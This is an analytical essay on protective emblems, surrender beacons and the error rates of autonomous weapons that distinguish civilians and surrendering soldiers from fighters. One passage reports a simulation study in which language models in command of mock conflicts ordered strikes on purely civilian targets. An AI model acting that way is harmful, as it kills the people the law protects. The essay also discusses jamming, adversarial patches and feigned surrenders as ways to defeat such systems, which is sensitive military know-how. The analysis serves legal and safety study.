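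Under the technical annex to Additional Protocol I, printed in Hansard (1995), the record of the British Parliament, the emblem should be visible from as far away as possible, particularly from the air. That distance depends heavily on the emblem's size. In tests in Ethiopia in 1936, described in the online history *hiding the emblem*, a pilot could easily make out a 9-metre flag from 2,200 metres up, but emblems of 1 metre or less were no longer visible at 200 metres.

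Emblems can be hard to see on infrared cameras for two reasons. Some cameras record reflected infrared light, in which red paint can look as bright as white, so the annex recommends painting the red parts over a black primer. Thermal cameras record emitted heat instead, and the red and white parts of a sign usually have the same temperature, so an ordinary emblem could be invisible to a pilot or drone relying on one. The ICRC's *Making the distinctive emblem visible to thermal imaging cameras* reports that special thermal tape made the cross visible in many situations, by day and at night.

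### A sign for every sensor

Hinck, Schöttler and colleagues (2024), in *A next-generation protective emblem*, propose an emblem that covers several parts of the spectrum at once. Most of the team work at the German armed forces' university in Hamburg, and the defence ministry funded the work. The ranges below are their rough estimates:

| Component | Range | How a weapon would read it | What can defeat it |
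|---|---|---|---|
| Painted sign | About 100 m | Object detector on camera images | Dirt, angle, darkness |
| Sign visible to thermal cameras | Up to kilometres | Object detector on heat images | Low resolution, other heat sources |
| Radar beacon | 1–100 km | Receiver decodes a position and a code | Jamming, large obstacles |
| Radio-frequency identification (RFID) tag | Metres to kilometres | Weapon sends a query and the tag returns its identity | Walls, other radio signals |

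For a hospital, the radio components would work together as follows:

1. A beacon at the hospital constantly broadcasts its position and a secure code.
2. An approaching weapon receives the signal and uses GPS to work out where it is relative to the hospital.
3. The weapon asks a database whether a protected site is registered at that position and whether the code is genuine.
4. If so, it sends a radio query to the hospital's RFID tag.
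5. When the tag replies, the weapon breaks off the attack and steers out of the protected zone.

Hinck and colleagues estimate that the exchange could begin up to 30 seconds before a missile arrives. A missile flying at 250 metres per second would then be 7.5 kilometres away.

Each check makes cheating harder but also adds a way for the protection to fail. If jamming cuts the link to the database, the weapon can't confirm that the signal comes from a hospital. Hinck and colleagues suggest referring unclear cases to a human, but the same jamming may also cut the link to that person. The designer then has to decide whether the weapon holds fire when it can't confirm a signal. If it does, a fighter with a transmitter and a jammer can stop attacks too. If it doesn't, jamming leaves the hospital unprotected.

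Moving units are harder to protect because an ambulance has no fixed position to register and a medic on foot can't carry a radar beacon. For people without a transmitter, Hinck and colleagues propose a "passive" emblem, in which a model combines ordinary and thermal images, estimates posture, and applies rules drawn from the Geneva Conventions. It would have to recognise the wounded, people surrendering and stretcher-bearers. But the model would be inferring status from appearance instead of detecting a mark, which brings back all the difficulties of that approach. Hinck and colleagues describe a design but give no test results.

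The radio scheme also suits a cruise missile better than a cheap drone, because grenades dropped by small drones usually have no sensors. In one of the incidents that prompted the proposal, a human was controlling the drone that attacked an apparently injured soldier in Ukraine.

### Proving that a signal is genuine

Unlike a red cross, which anyone can paint, a digital signal can carry proof of who issued it. Hinck and colleagues propose using digital certificates, which browsers use to check a website's identity. A trusted body (they suggest the ICRC) would sign a small file linking a hospital to a cryptographic key, and the weapon would carry the means to check that signature. Since an enemy could record the file and replay it elsewhere, the hospital would also have to answer a new challenge each time, using a secret it never transmits.

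The standard file takes up 1 to 2 kilobytes, but a passive RFID tag holds about 1 kilobyte, so engineers would have to shrink the file. The ICRC could cancel the certificate of a hospital that misused it, or cancel all the certificates of the offending side. Cancelling them all would also invalidate the beacons of hospitals that had done nothing wrong, although the law would still protect those hospitals. A weapon that had lost its data link might be using an outdated list of cancelled certificates.

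Devitt and colleagues prefer Whiteflag, an open standard for sending protective signs and other messages over a blockchain, a shared record that is very hard to alter. Hinck and colleagues considered blockchains but rejected them because who deserves an emblem is a political question that software can't settle. Whiteflag lets aid organisations encrypt messages so that potentially hostile parties can't read them. Encryption protects against an enemy who wants to attack hospitals deliberately, but weapons that can't read the messages can't use them to avoid hitting hospitals by mistake.

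Authentication shows who issued a signal but not what is happening next to the transmitter, so an army could park a rocket launcher beside a genuine hospital beacon. Hinck and colleagues think the temptation to do this would be greater than with a painted cross, because the signal could halt a drone's attack without human involvement. Even a pause for human review would give the target time to shoot the drone down. The drone might also never report that a beacon had turned it away, so the attacker might not learn of the misuse.

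### Beacons for surrender

A surrender beacon would let soldiers give up by switching on an internationally agreed radio signal. Sparrow finds this plausible for aircraft, ships and armoured vehicles, where a beacon would also make surrendering to humans easier. He doubts that every infantry unit would carry one, let alone every soldier.

His other objection would apply even if everyone had a beacon. The weapon would still have to recognise other signs of surrender, such as raised hands, unless the beacon became the only accepted way to surrender to it. In that case, a soldier who had lost his beacon or whose battery was flat couldn't surrender to the weapon at all.

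Sparrow leaves open whether such a rule would be acceptable. It might come too close to denying quarter. But no method guarantees that every attempt to surrender succeeds, so designers might have done enough by building weapons that obey the beacon. Either way, states would have to change Article 41 before a weapon could lawfully ignore raised hands.

Beacons look much better as an addition to cameras than as a replacement. Suppose that 1,000 soldiers try to surrender, 900 of them have beacons, and 95% of the beacons work. Suppose also that a camera system recognises 60% of surrenders, whether or not the soldier has a beacon. (These numbers are invented.)

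- **Cameras alone** miss 400 soldiers.
- **Beacons alone** miss 145.
- **Both together** miss 58.

A beacon can't help someone who is unconscious. It can also endanger a conscious bearer, because its signal may reveal his position to anyone with a receiver, including commanders on his own side who punish desertion. Devitt and colleagues suggest that soldiers could also surrender by text message over a neutral channel such as Whiteflag. Encryption could hide the message's contents, but direction-finding equipment might still locate the transmitter.

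Beacons would also make it easier to feign surrender, because pressing a switch takes less effort than leaving cover with empty hands. If each beacon were registered to one soldier, an army could at least discover that someone had surrendered and then fought again.

### A narrow duty to hold fire

In *AI in Weapons*, the Australian researchers Scholz and Galliott propose a more modest use of recognition. Their "minimally-just" AI, or MinAI, is meant to prevent attacks on protected symbols, protected sites and people signalling surrender. It would never choose a target. Devitt and colleagues, including Scholz, develop the idea into a safeguard that lets the weapon fire only if both the operator and the machine classify the target as unprotected.

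Suppose operators are considering 100 marked hospitals as targets and fail to recognise 10 of them. If the machine recognises 70% of those 10 and blocks those attacks, the number of hospitals attacked falls from 10 to 3. However, the machine will also sometimes block a lawful attack.

The real benefit could be smaller, because operators and machines often fail for the same reasons. Devitt and colleagues say that coalition forces in Yemen mistakenly attacked hospitals that displayed a red crescent and had reported their locations. A detector might have caught some of these mistakes, but not from a thermal image that didn't show the crescent. A machine that also checked the reported locations would have had a better chance.

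Galliott and Scholz acknowledge that enemies may fool the model or use protected signs as cover, and conclude that the moral case for using it still holds. Their conclusion is persuasive for hospitals. If someone uses an adversarial patch to hide a red cross from the model, the hospital is no worse off than if the weapon had no model, provided the operator still checks as carefully as before. But operators who come to rely on the model may check less carefully.

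The risk of faked emblems is harder to dismiss. Devitt and colleagues propose that if an army paints a red cross on a tank, the software should also detect the tank's silhouette. But Hinck and colleagues show two British armoured vehicles of the same type, one used by engineers and the other by medics, with only small emblems to tell them apart. Software that treated every cross on an armoured vehicle as suspect would also treat the medics' vehicle as suspect.

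Less evidence supports the surrender part of the duty. Devitt and colleagues show a classifier correctly labelling a white flag, hands behind a head, and two people with raised hands standing apart from a rifle, but they give no error rates. The duty also leaves out most civilians, since a weapon could hold fire at every emblem and white flag and still kill a farmer it mistook for a fighter.

### When reflective clothing confuses a detector

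A mark that helps humans see someone can make a machine less likely to respond to them. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body funded by insurers, tested this on cars that brake automatically for pedestrians. Kidd and Spivey (2025) drove three such cars at 40 kilometres per hour towards an adult mannequin crossing the road at night (*A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*). The mannequin wore black clothes, white clothes, a reflective jacket, or black clothes with reflective strips on the limbs and joints. Such strips help human drivers recognise a walking person's movement.

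The Honda CR-V braked for black or white clothing when there was street lighting, but it never braked for the jacket or the strips. The Mazda CX-5 never braked for the strips either. When the mannequin wore plain black, the Mazda cut its speed by an average of 30% without street lighting and 84% under the brightest lighting. The jacket raised the reduction without street lighting to 53%. The Subaru Forester stopped in time in all but one of its 53 trials, and the exception involved the strips.

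Kidd and Spivey suggest that the strips may have made the body look like separate segments. They ran at most three trials per condition, and because they measured braking, they couldn't see what the software had detected. They left open whether strips on the bright fluorescent clothing that road workers wear would have the same effect.

AAA's *Performance of Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Systems* (2025), from the American Automobile Association, tested that kind of clothing on four other cars. By day it did no harm. The night-time results were mixed:

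| Car | Collisions avoided, ordinary clothing | Collisions avoided, high-visibility clothing |
|---|---|---|
| Honda Accord | 2 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Toyota Camry | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Chevrolet Malibu | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Tesla Model 3 | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

The high-visibility clothing slightly increased the number of collisions avoided across all four cars, from 12 to 13 out of 20. But the Accord didn't warn or brake in any of its five runs with the clothing. Five runs is a small sample, though the CR-V's similar failure makes chance a less likely explanation.

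Carmakers can fix such a problem once they know about it, but the designer of a new vest for medics would have to test it on the detectors that enemy weapons use, which armies normally keep secret. Devitt and colleagues mention that states could publish their protective software. That would let aid organisations test their markings, but it would also help people forge them.

### People without a mark

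An emblem signals protection but does not create it, so an unmarked clinic is still protected. Most civilians have no emblem they could lawfully wear. Chatham House notes that in certain recent conflicts, some medical services deliberately left their emblem off because they feared it was attracting fire. Others may be unable to afford new equipment. Swissinfo reports this concern about a separate ICRC project, a digital emblem for the computer systems of medical and humanitarian organisations.

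As a mark becomes more widely used, its absence looks more suspicious. Suppose a region has 1,000 buildings, 20 of which are clinics. Before anyone installs beacons, a building has a 2% chance of being a clinic. If 18 clinics then get beacons, the chance that a building without one is a clinic falls to 2 in 982, or about 0.2%. An army might reasonably conclude that buildings without beacons need less checking. The two clinics without beacons could then be in more danger than before, even though the beacons protect the other 18.

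Hinck and colleagues suggest reversing the default for people on foot. Every portable weapon would carry an RFID tag, and an autonomous weapon would treat anyone without a tag as protected. This fits the rule on doubt much better, because a missing or broken tag would lead the weapon to hold fire. But manufacturers everywhere would have to cooperate, and someone would have to tag all the rifles already in use. A fighter could gain protection by pulling the tag off, and keeping it might help the enemy find him. The tag would also mark a shepherd's rifle and a medic's pistol, so the system would still have to work out which armed people it may attack.

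## Can the legal categories be learned from data at all?

A model can probably learn from data to recognise soldiers who surrender with familiar signs, because the law treats surrender as something a person expresses outwardly. It is much less likely to learn to recognise who is taking a direct part in hostilities, because that can depend on the person's purpose, which no sensor records.

People who say that machines "can't" learn the categories of IHL may mean three different things:

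- **The categories are unlearnable in principle.** Applying them takes a kind of judgement that no amount of data can give a machine.
- **Sensors don't record the answer.** A machine might apply the law well if it knew the facts, but it can't get the facts from a camera or a radar.
- **Nobody has managed it yet.** Current models and datasets fall short, but better ones might succeed.

If the categories are unlearnable in principle, no technical progress would justify leaving these decisions to a machine. If sensors are the problem, an army could add other information, such as intelligence reports, or use the machine only where its sensors are good enough. If the categories are learnable but no model has learned them yet, a ban based on this failure would need review whenever models improve.

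### Four conditions for learning

For a classifier trained on labelled video clips to work in war, four conditions have to hold:

1. **Agreed labels.** Competent judges who know the facts of a case mostly give it the same label.
2. **Informative inputs.** The clip contains something that differs between people with different labels.
3. **Representative examples.** The training clips resemble the ones the model will meet, including the people who are easy to confuse.
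4. **Stable signals.** A sign that meant surrender in the training data still means surrender when the weapon is in use.

Telling cats from dogs meets all four conditions. People agree on which is which, a photograph shows the difference, millions of photographs exist, and cats have no reason to imitate dogs.

The claim that the categories are unlearnable in principle is mostly an objection to the labels, because it implies that no fixed set of answers could stand in for judgement. The claim about sensors is an objection to the inputs, and the claim that nobody has managed it yet is largely about examples. Even if all three claims are rejected, unstable signals are still a problem, because an enemy can change what a gesture means after a model has learned it.

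### When the judges disagree

Annotators can disagree because they can't see what happened or because they read the law differently. These causes need different remedies.

A poor view is the easier problem. *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration* (Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) discusses CIFAR-10, a standard image set whose makers found pictures by searching for each class name and then shrank them to 32 by 32 pixels. Other researchers later collected about 50 human labels for each of 10,000 shrunken pictures. If disagreement among the labelers measured how ambiguous the pictures were, no model could have had an error rate below a certain level. But a Vision Transformer went below it, misclassifying only 0.05% of the pictures in a two-class version of the task.

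The tiny pictures therefore held more information than people could use. An army could find out what really happened from troops on the ground or a closer camera, then train a model to predict it from distant, blurry footage. Disagreement among analysts about a drone clip doesn't show that a machine would fail on it too.

Better footage can't settle a disagreement about the law. States differ on whether a white flag means surrender, and the experts who met for the ICRC's guidance on direct participation didn't all accept the result. Umbrello and Wood note that a soldier knocked unconscious in a fight is protected as hors de combat, but one asleep in his barracks is not, although neither can defend himself. They conclude that lawyers' understanding of the status isn't fully coherent.

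If five lawyers know every fact about a case and still split three to two, a model that gives one answer can match a randomly chosen lawyer at most 60% of the time. The model can score 100% in testing if developers use the majority view as the label, but only because that label omits the two dissenting opinions.

An army can get round this disagreement by choosing one reading of the law, as it already does when it writes a manual for its soldiers. The model would then learn that state's version of surrender and might break the law as the state's allies understand it. A more cautious designer could label people as protected whenever any serious reading protects them. For white flags, this would restrict an army little. It would restrict the army far more if the designer included Umbrello and Wood's own reading, which protects some healthy, armed soldiers who are powerless against the attacker.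 Disagreement therefore doesn't make learning impossible, but somebody has to choose which reading of the law to train the model on.

### The error no model can remove

Even with perfect labels, two people with different statuses can produce the same sensor reading. The error this causes is called irreducible error, or the Bayes error:

R* = E[1 − max P(status | input)]

- **P(status | input)** is the share of people with a given status among all those who would produce exactly this reading.
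- **max** picks the most common status, which is the best guess available.
- **1 − max** is therefore how often the best guess is wrong for this reading.
- **E** averages the result over all the readings the system will meet.

A short clip might show a soldier's hands moving on a rifle. If 60% of the soldiers in identical clips are laying the rifle down and 40% are raising it, the best guess is "laying it down", which is wrong 40% of the time. No model can have a lower error rate on these clips, even with more computing power or a million more copies of the same clip.

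The figure for the whole system also depends on how common such clips are. If they made up 10% of the total and the best guess were wrong on 1% of the rest, irreducible error would be 0.1 × 40% + 0.9 × 1%, or 4.9%. (These numbers and the ones that follow are invented.)

A longer clip may lower the error floor. For example, of 100 soldiers in the ambiguous clip, 60 might be laying a rifle down and 40 raising one. A second later, 50 have visibly let go of their rifles and 30 have theirs at the shoulder. The other 20, 10 of whom are surrendering, still look alike. The best model would still misclassify 10 of the 100, so the floor drops from 40% to 10%. But waiting that second also gives 30 soldiers time to aim. If the extra second showed only smoke, the floor would stay at 40%.

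Information from outside the clip can also lower the minimum error rate. If the soldiers' commander has just announced over the radio that the unit is giving up, perhaps 95% of those in the same short clip are laying their rifles down, so the best guess is wrong only 5% of the time. The claim that a status "can't be learned from sensor data" is therefore incomplete without specifying which sensors are used, how long they observe, and what other information the machine has.

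Irreducible error limits accuracy, but it doesn't determine how many protected people a weapon attacks. In the 60–40 case, the most accurate model classifies everyone as surrendering, so the weapon attacks nobody. If the proportions were reversed, the most accurate model would classify everyone as a threat, and the weapon would attack all 40 who were surrendering. A designer who cares more about sparing those 40 than about overall accuracy would have the weapon hold its fire in both cases.

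The error floor is difficult to measure because nobody knows the true class probabilities. Ushio and colleagues start from a simple estimate for two classes that depends on them, averaging the probability of the less likely class over all inputs. To estimate these probabilities for surrender, an army would need many near-identical clips and reliable knowledge of what each soldier was doing.

### Facts outside the picture

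Some of the missing facts are recorded elsewhere. In a variant of Umbrello and Wood's supply train example, every strong bridge on the route is down, so the tanks aboard can't reach the fighting. They argue that the soldiers on the train are therefore out of combat. Few armies would accept that conclusion, but the example shows how legal status could depend on something many kilometres from the target. A map with current damage reports could show the state of the bridges, which a camera pointed at the train could not.

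Other facts are not recorded anywhere. The ICRC's weapons thief, for example, may not have told anyone why he is stealing. In such cases the claim about sensors holds for any technology, and adding a map would not help.

Surrender is different because it has to be expressed. A person is protected if they clearly express an intention to give up and the attacker should have recognised this in the circumstances. Umbrello and Wood note that this makes the protection more objective than some others in the law of war.

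This reading changes what a model has to learn. If even a careful observer with every available source of information couldn't have told the two groups in the ambiguous clip apart, then none of the 60 soldiers laying down their rifles has yet *clearly* expressed surrender. All 100 soldiers then have the same legal status, so the irreducible error on the legal question falls to zero, although it is still 40% on the factual question of who is giving up.

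That is a good legal answer to the objection that machines can't see intentions, though it would do less to reassure the 60 soldiers. It is also limited by attackers' duty to do everything feasible to verify a target. If waiting another second was feasible, they must be judged on what they would have recognised after waiting, so an army can't make its errors lawful by giving the machine too short a clip.

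The answer works for surrender and partly for wounds, since people should often recognise a serious injury. It works much less well for civilians, who don't have to express anything to be protected.

### Does applying the law always take a human?

The ICRC makes the most developed case that these categories are hard to reduce to a target profile. Deciding whether a person is protected means assessing status, conduct, intent and causality, all of which depend on context, and the signals that might matter can't all be listed. A wounded soldier, for example, may lie still, gesture incoherently in pain, or move towards the enemy's line to get help. A target profile is general and is set before anyone knows who will trigger it. The ICRC concludes that no profile is likely to cover all the signals of protection, and that only humans can reliably judge the context.

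The anthropologist Lucy Suchman had made a similar argument at a UN meeting in Geneva. In *Situational awareness and adherence to the principle of distinction*, Suchman (2016) contrasts rules in AI with military rules, which always need interpreting in a specific situation. A soldier ordered to spare anyone who surrenders still has to judge whether a man crawling out of a cellar is surrendering.

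These arguments are strong against a hand-written profile, such as "hands not raised and rifle present", but weaker against a learned model, which doesn't need a complete list of signals. Models can recognise dogs across endless combinations of breed, pose and lighting. An open-ended list of signals rules out learning only if the relationship between the signals and status is too irregular.

Some evidence suggests that machines can interpret legal rules when given the facts. In WARBENCH, Li and colleagues gave nine language models 136 written scenarios based on real conflicts since 1945, with answers annotated by experts in military law. The scenarios included human shields, cultural sites and military targets next to protected buildings. Some small models did badly, but Claude Opus 4.6 made a lawful recommendation in 92% of the relevant decisions. Asking models to reason explicitly before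 answering reduced violations.

The 92% score is evidence against the claim that machines cannot, in principle, make legal judgements. But the written scenarios supplied facts that a drone would have to discover, and experts had already settled the answers. When Li and colleagues removed parts of the information, performance dropped sharply. The result therefore doesn't show whether a drone's sensors could gather the facts needed for such judgements.

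A model may also learn which targets the law protects and still order strikes on them. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) put three language models in charge of simulated conflicts lasting 14 turns and counted strikes on purely civilian targets. LLaMA-3.1 ordered an average of 3.5 such strikes per simulation, GPT-4o 1.5 and Gemini-2.5 0.9. The simulations used no cameras, so these strikes were not errors of vision. The models are now old, and the averages are uncertain. The average for LLaMA-3.1 could plausibly be anywhere from about 2 to 5.

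Part of the ICRC's argument concerns who must decide, so it would hold even if a classifier were perfect. In the ICRC's view, IHL requires a human to determine that an attack is lawful, and someone who activates an autonomous weapon can't do this for a person the weapon has yet to find. The ICRC would limit such weapons to targets whose legal classification is likely to stay the same between activation and strike. A type of military submarine meets this test, but people meet it least of all, and a utility truck that soldiers have borrowed also fails because fleeing civilians may be using similar ones.

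Others reject that reading of the law. The legal scholar Tim McFarland writes that no rule of IHL appears to exclude some reliance on machines. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) goes further, arguing that critics misunderstand the principle of distinction.

### Winter's argument about judgement

*The Compatibility of Autonomous Weapons with the Principle of Distinction* (Winter, 2020) divides the task into observation, recognition and judgement. Winter argued that machines may already have surpassed humans at observing and recognising, but that their capacity for judgement was still far more limited. Winter therefore concluded that using autonomous weapons with the technology of the time would be unlawful.

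Winter's conclusion is about current technology rather than what is possible in principle, so better judgement in machines would weaken it. The scores on written scenarios are some evidence that their judgement has improved since 2020. The other half of the argument now seems to overrate machines, at least on a battlefield, because detectors often miss people who are hidden, prone or in smoke.

In JURIST's *Autonomous Weapons Are Outrunning the Law That Governs Them* (2026), Winter still calls for human supervision throughout an operation, but now mainly because of bias in AI. The commentary cites the State of Palestine's 2023 warning that a system might associate all men of military age with fighters. Developers can partly fix this kind of bias, so it doesn't show that the categories are unlearnable either.

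### Making the law more measurable

Instead of asking whether machines can learn the law as it stands, one can ask whether the law will change to suit machines. Vestner (2024), in *The Law of Targeting’s Mechanisation and Objectivisation*, predicts that it will. Vestner is a director at the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP), a foundation that the Swiss government supports. His argument is that software needs precise parameters, so an army that uses it for targeting has to spell out what it previously left to a reasonable commander. He calls this "objectivisation" and expects it to affect several categories:

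- **Direct participation.** Two of the ICRC's three tests, harm and direct causation, are open to observation. The third, the purpose of the act, is not. Vestner expects armies to infer it from behaviour, for example by defining in advance which actions count.
- **Surrender.** A system can look for the common signs, such as raised hands.
- **Wounds and sickness.** One existing proposal protects anyone who needs medical help and commits no hostile act, which leaves less to guess about the person's intentions.
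- **Doubt.** An army can set a minimum level of certainty, such as 80%. Vestner argues that it must be at least 50%, because below that a target is more likely to be unlawful than lawful.

Allied states could make the labels more consistent by agreeing on a list of signs that always count as surrender. Soldiers would also know which signs were safe to use. The list would have to be a minimum, since the law also protects people who surrender in other ways.

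But Vestner's prediction about how armies will apply the law is not evidence that machines will apply it accurately. For surrender, he relies on the trial by Devitt and colleagues, who gave examples of correct labels but no error rates.

Defining a legal category by a measurable substitute can also make it learnable by changing who falls into it. Suppose 100 civilians steal weapons from military bases, 30 of them to help the enemy and 70 to make money. If an army defines every such theft as direct participation, camera footage of the theft is enough to classify the thief, and irreducible error under the new definition falls to zero. The machine would still attack 70 people whom the law protects. Vestner himself compares the approach to signature strikes.

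A less obvious flaw in the threshold for doubt is that a model's probabilities can match reality on average without distinguishing between individuals, as Ushio and colleagues point out. In an area with 850 fighters and 150 protected people, a model that gave everyone an 85% chance of being a fighter would be perfectly calibrated. But an 80% threshold would then classify all 1,000 people as fighters, including the 150 who are protected. A threshold can't enforce the rule on doubt unless the model can also tell fighters from protected people.

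### Why the right examples are hard to get

Training data may lack the cases that matter, even where lawyers agree and the camera has a clear view. Staged surrenders tend to omit these cases, and combat footage has a different gap.

Suppose an army meets 100 soldiers whose gestures are ambiguous. It attacks the 50 who look most threatening and captures the rest. It can question the prisoners and label the video clips of them with some confidence, but it may never learn what the dead were trying to do. The verified examples therefore come mostly from people who looked less threatening, and training on them does little to correct a model's errors in the cases where the weapon is most likely to fire.

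If the army labels people it killed as threats because it attacked them, it trains the model to repeat the army's mistakes. It could instead leave clips of those attacks out of the training data, or have investigators examine some of them for other evidence, such as where the rifles lay. Staging ambiguous movements would also help. Money and effort could reduce these practical obstacles.

### When the enemy learns too

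Unlike weather and terrain, which can also differ from the training data, an enemy can change its behaviour in response to the model. Suppose that 1,000 soldiers raise their hands, 990 sincerely and 10 as a trick. A machine that always spares people with raised hands would correctly treat the gesture as surrender 99% of the time.

Suppose fighters notice that the machine never attacks anyone with raised hands, and feigned surrenders rise from 10 to 200 while sincere ones stay at 990. Feigned surrenders now make up 200 out of 1,190, or 17%. The model recognises raised hands as well as before, but if sincere and feigned surrenders look the same on camera, the irreducible error in telling them apart has risen from 1% to 17%.

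The army could respond by letting the machine attack some people with raised hands. If it attacked half of them at random, it would stop 100 feints and kill 495 soldiers who were sincerely surrendering. This policy would be unlawful, and enemy soldiers would learn that surrender is pointless.

A better approach would be to make feints less useful. A fighter loses little by raising his hands for a minute, but if he leaves his rifle and walks 100 metres away, he loses the means to fight. If the machine does not fire on anyone with raised hands and keeps watching the rifles, anyone who goes back for one can become a lawful target again. This approach doesn't work against a hidden pistol or a suicide vest, and it requires a drone to stay long enough to watch.

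Retraining the model takes time, because the army has to collect new cases, establish which surrenders were false, and test the result. A weapon that kept learning during an attack could adapt faster, but the ICRC considers such weapons likely to be indiscriminate by nature, because the user can't foresee what they will do. Updates would have to come between missions, and the enemy could change tactics again in the meantime.

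Adaptation can also make signals clearer. If an army announced that its machines look for an abandoned rifle and open hands, soldiers who wanted to surrender could make sure to show both. But other fighters could learn from the same announcement what to fake. It is unclear which effect would be larger. That probably depends on how much fighters gain by feigning surrender and whether the machine is the only observer.

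### Which categories are easier to learn

The table applies the four conditions to the main categories. The ratings are rough judgements, not measurements.

| Category | Agreed labels | Informative inputs | Representative examples | Stable signals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soldier in uniform | Mostly | Usually, in a clear view | Fairly easy to collect | Fairly stable |
| Surrender with familiar signs | Mostly | Usually, given a few seconds | Easy to stage, hard to get from combat | Only while feints are rare |
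| Marked medical staff | Mostly | Only if the mark is visible | Easy to stage | Only while misuse is rare |
| Severe wounds or unconsciousness | In clear cases | Partly, given time | Mostly acted | Easy to feign |
| Fighter in civilian clothes | Often disputed | Rarely from one camera | Few with a verified status | Fighters adapt |
| Direct participation in hostilities | Often disputed | Not when it turns on purpose | Few with a verified status | Participants adapt |

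Uniforms and familiar signs of surrender are the easiest for machines to learn. People display both partly so that others will recognise them. This also makes signs of surrender easy to copy, so an enemy can readily exploit the protection that machines learn best.

Severe wounds are of intermediate difficulty. They leave physical evidence, but a weapon may not have time to collect it, and experts may disagree about how badly hurt someone must be to be protected. Fighters in civilian clothes are harder to identify, though long surveillance can help.

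Direct participation is the hardest category to learn, though some cases are much easier than others. When a civilian fires a mortar at troops, camera footage provides strong evidence of harm and causation, and the purpose is seldom in doubt. A machine could be trained to recognise only such obvious cases and to treat every other civilian as protected. It would miss many lawful targets, including the weapons thief who is helping the enemy, but it would not have to infer anyone's motives.

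## What error rate would be low enough, and could a test show it?

International humanitarian law sets no acceptable error rate for telling protected people from lawful targets. No single figure would suit every battlefield, because the harm from a given rate depends on who is in front of the weapon. A test can show that errors are rare in the conditions the testers reproduced, but that takes thousands of separate trials for each set of conditions. The result may not hold once an enemy chooses the conditions.

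### Ninety-five per cent of whom?

Suppose that a classifier is right about 95% of fighters and 95% of protected people. An army uses it on 1,000 people in a village and on 1,000 people at a front line. (These numbers, and those in the examples that follow, are invented.)

| | Village | Front line |
|---|---|---|
| Fighters | 20 | 980 |
| Protected people | 980 civilians | 20 soldiers surrendering |
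| Fighters flagged as targets | 19 | 931 |
| Protected people flagged as targets | 49 | 1 |
| Share of flagged people who are fighters | 28% | 99.9% |
| Share of protected people flagged | 5% | 5% |

The classifier has a 1 in 20 chance of flagging a soldier who surrenders at the front, the same as for a villager. Most of the people it flags in the village are civilians, but nearly all of those it flags at the front are fighters. A commander who looked only at the share of flagged people who are fighters would therefore think the weapon almost perfect at the front.

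The two results differ because of the base rate:

share of flagged people who are fighters = b·h / [b·h + (1 − b)·f]

- **b** is the share of people present who are fighters, 2% in the village.
- **h** is the share of fighters whom the classifier flags, 95%.
- **f** is the share of protected people whom it flags, 5%.

For half of the flagged villagers to be fighters, f would have to fall to about 1.9%. For 95% of them to be fighters, the classifier could flag only one of the 980 civilians, an error rate of about 1 in 1,000.

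Even an error rate of 1 in 1,000 per check may be too high for a weapon that scans many people. A drone that checks 10,000 civilians a day, once each, will wrongly flag about ten of them. It may also check each person many times. If errors are independent, a civilian checked 1,000 times has a 63% chance of being wrongly flagged at least once. Real errors tend to recur on the same people, so the true figure would be lower, and designers can require several flags before the weapon fires. Still, a buyer can't work out the risk per person from the error rate per image alone.

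### When to hold fire

A weapon that abstains when it is unsure needs a rule for how sure is sure enough. Decision theory supplies one. Let p be the probability that a person is protected, C_wrong the cost of striking a protected person, and C_miss the cost of sparing a fighter. Attacking has an expected cost of p × C_wrong, and holding fire has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_miss. Attacking is the cheaper choice when

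p × C_wrong < (1 − p) × C_miss

which rearranges to

p < C_miss / (C_miss + C_wrong)

If striking a protected person is as bad as failing to attack a lawful target, the weapon attacks whenever the probability that the person is protected is below 50%. If striking a protected person is nine times as bad, the limit is 10%, and if it is 99 times as bad, the limit is 1%.

The formula can also be used to calculate how much worse one error is than the other under a given certainty threshold. Vestner's example of a minimum certainty of 80% implies that killing a protected person is only four times as bad as letting a fighter go, and his floor of 50% treats the two as equally bad. Any army that programs a minimum certainty into a weapon has accepted some such ratio, even if nobody in the army discussed it.

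In the village, a flagged person has a 72% chance of being a civilian, so under the rule the weapon would hold fire on everyone it flags, even if striking a protected person counted as no worse than sparing a fighter. At the front, fighters are so common that 49 of the 68 people the classifier labels as surrendering are really fighters. If the two errors counted as equally bad, the weapon would attack all 68, including the 19 who are not fighters. It would spare them only if striking a protected person counted as at least 2.6 times as bad as sparing a fighter.

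That conflicts with the law. A soldier who has clearly put his hands up is protected however rare surrender is in his unit, because the attacker should have recognised the sign. An army could avoid this conflict by using the formula only for people who show no recognisable sign of protection.

The harm from a wrong decision also varies from one encounter to the next, which a fixed threshold does not account for. A fighter about to shoot at a patrol is much more dangerous to spare than one walking away from an unmanned drone. The ICRC's 2009 guidance lets urgency and the harm to either side affect how much certainty an attacker needs. In the formula, these factors change C_miss.

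Lawyers can object to using a formula to set an acceptable error rate. The law's rule on doubt contains no number, and the ICRC describes the question as whether there are "sufficient indicators to warrant an attack", a judgement it thinks no numerical value can replace. IHL also bans direct attacks on civilians outright, whatever the military gain. The formula doesn't answer these objections, but it makes explicit a trade-off that the software would otherwise contain without anyone having chosen it.

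### Why a confident score can be wrong

The rule works only if p is close to the truth, and distribution shift can make a model's scores badly wrong in two ways.

A model's scores can become wrong when the base rate changes. Suppose that developers calibrated a model on equal numbers of fighters and civilians, and that it gives a man a 95% chance of being a fighter, or odds of 19 to 1. In the village, civilians outnumber fighters by 49 to 1, so the correct odds are 19 to 49, or a 28% chance. The model would still give 95% for the same picture. An army could correct the score if it knew what share of the people in the village were fighters, but it often doesn't.

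The other is an unfamiliar appearance. Training adjusts a model's scores only on the images in the training set, and nothing ensures that the score for a different kind of image will fall near the middle of the scale. A model trained without images of crutches might score one at 0.97 for "rifle". Abstention then fails to protect the people who need it, because a score that high doesn't trigger it. Developers can add a separate check for unfamiliar images, but it will miss some of them, so it needs testing too.

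### What 3,000 clean trials can show

Suppose that testers show a system n protected people, in independent trials, and it never flags one as a target. If its true error rate is r, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − r)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the error rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − r)ⁿ = 0.05, so r ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is very close to −3. Showing that the error rate is below 1 in 1,000 therefore takes about 3,000 error-free trials. Every trial must involve protected people, because trials with fighters don't measure the rate of wrongful engagements.

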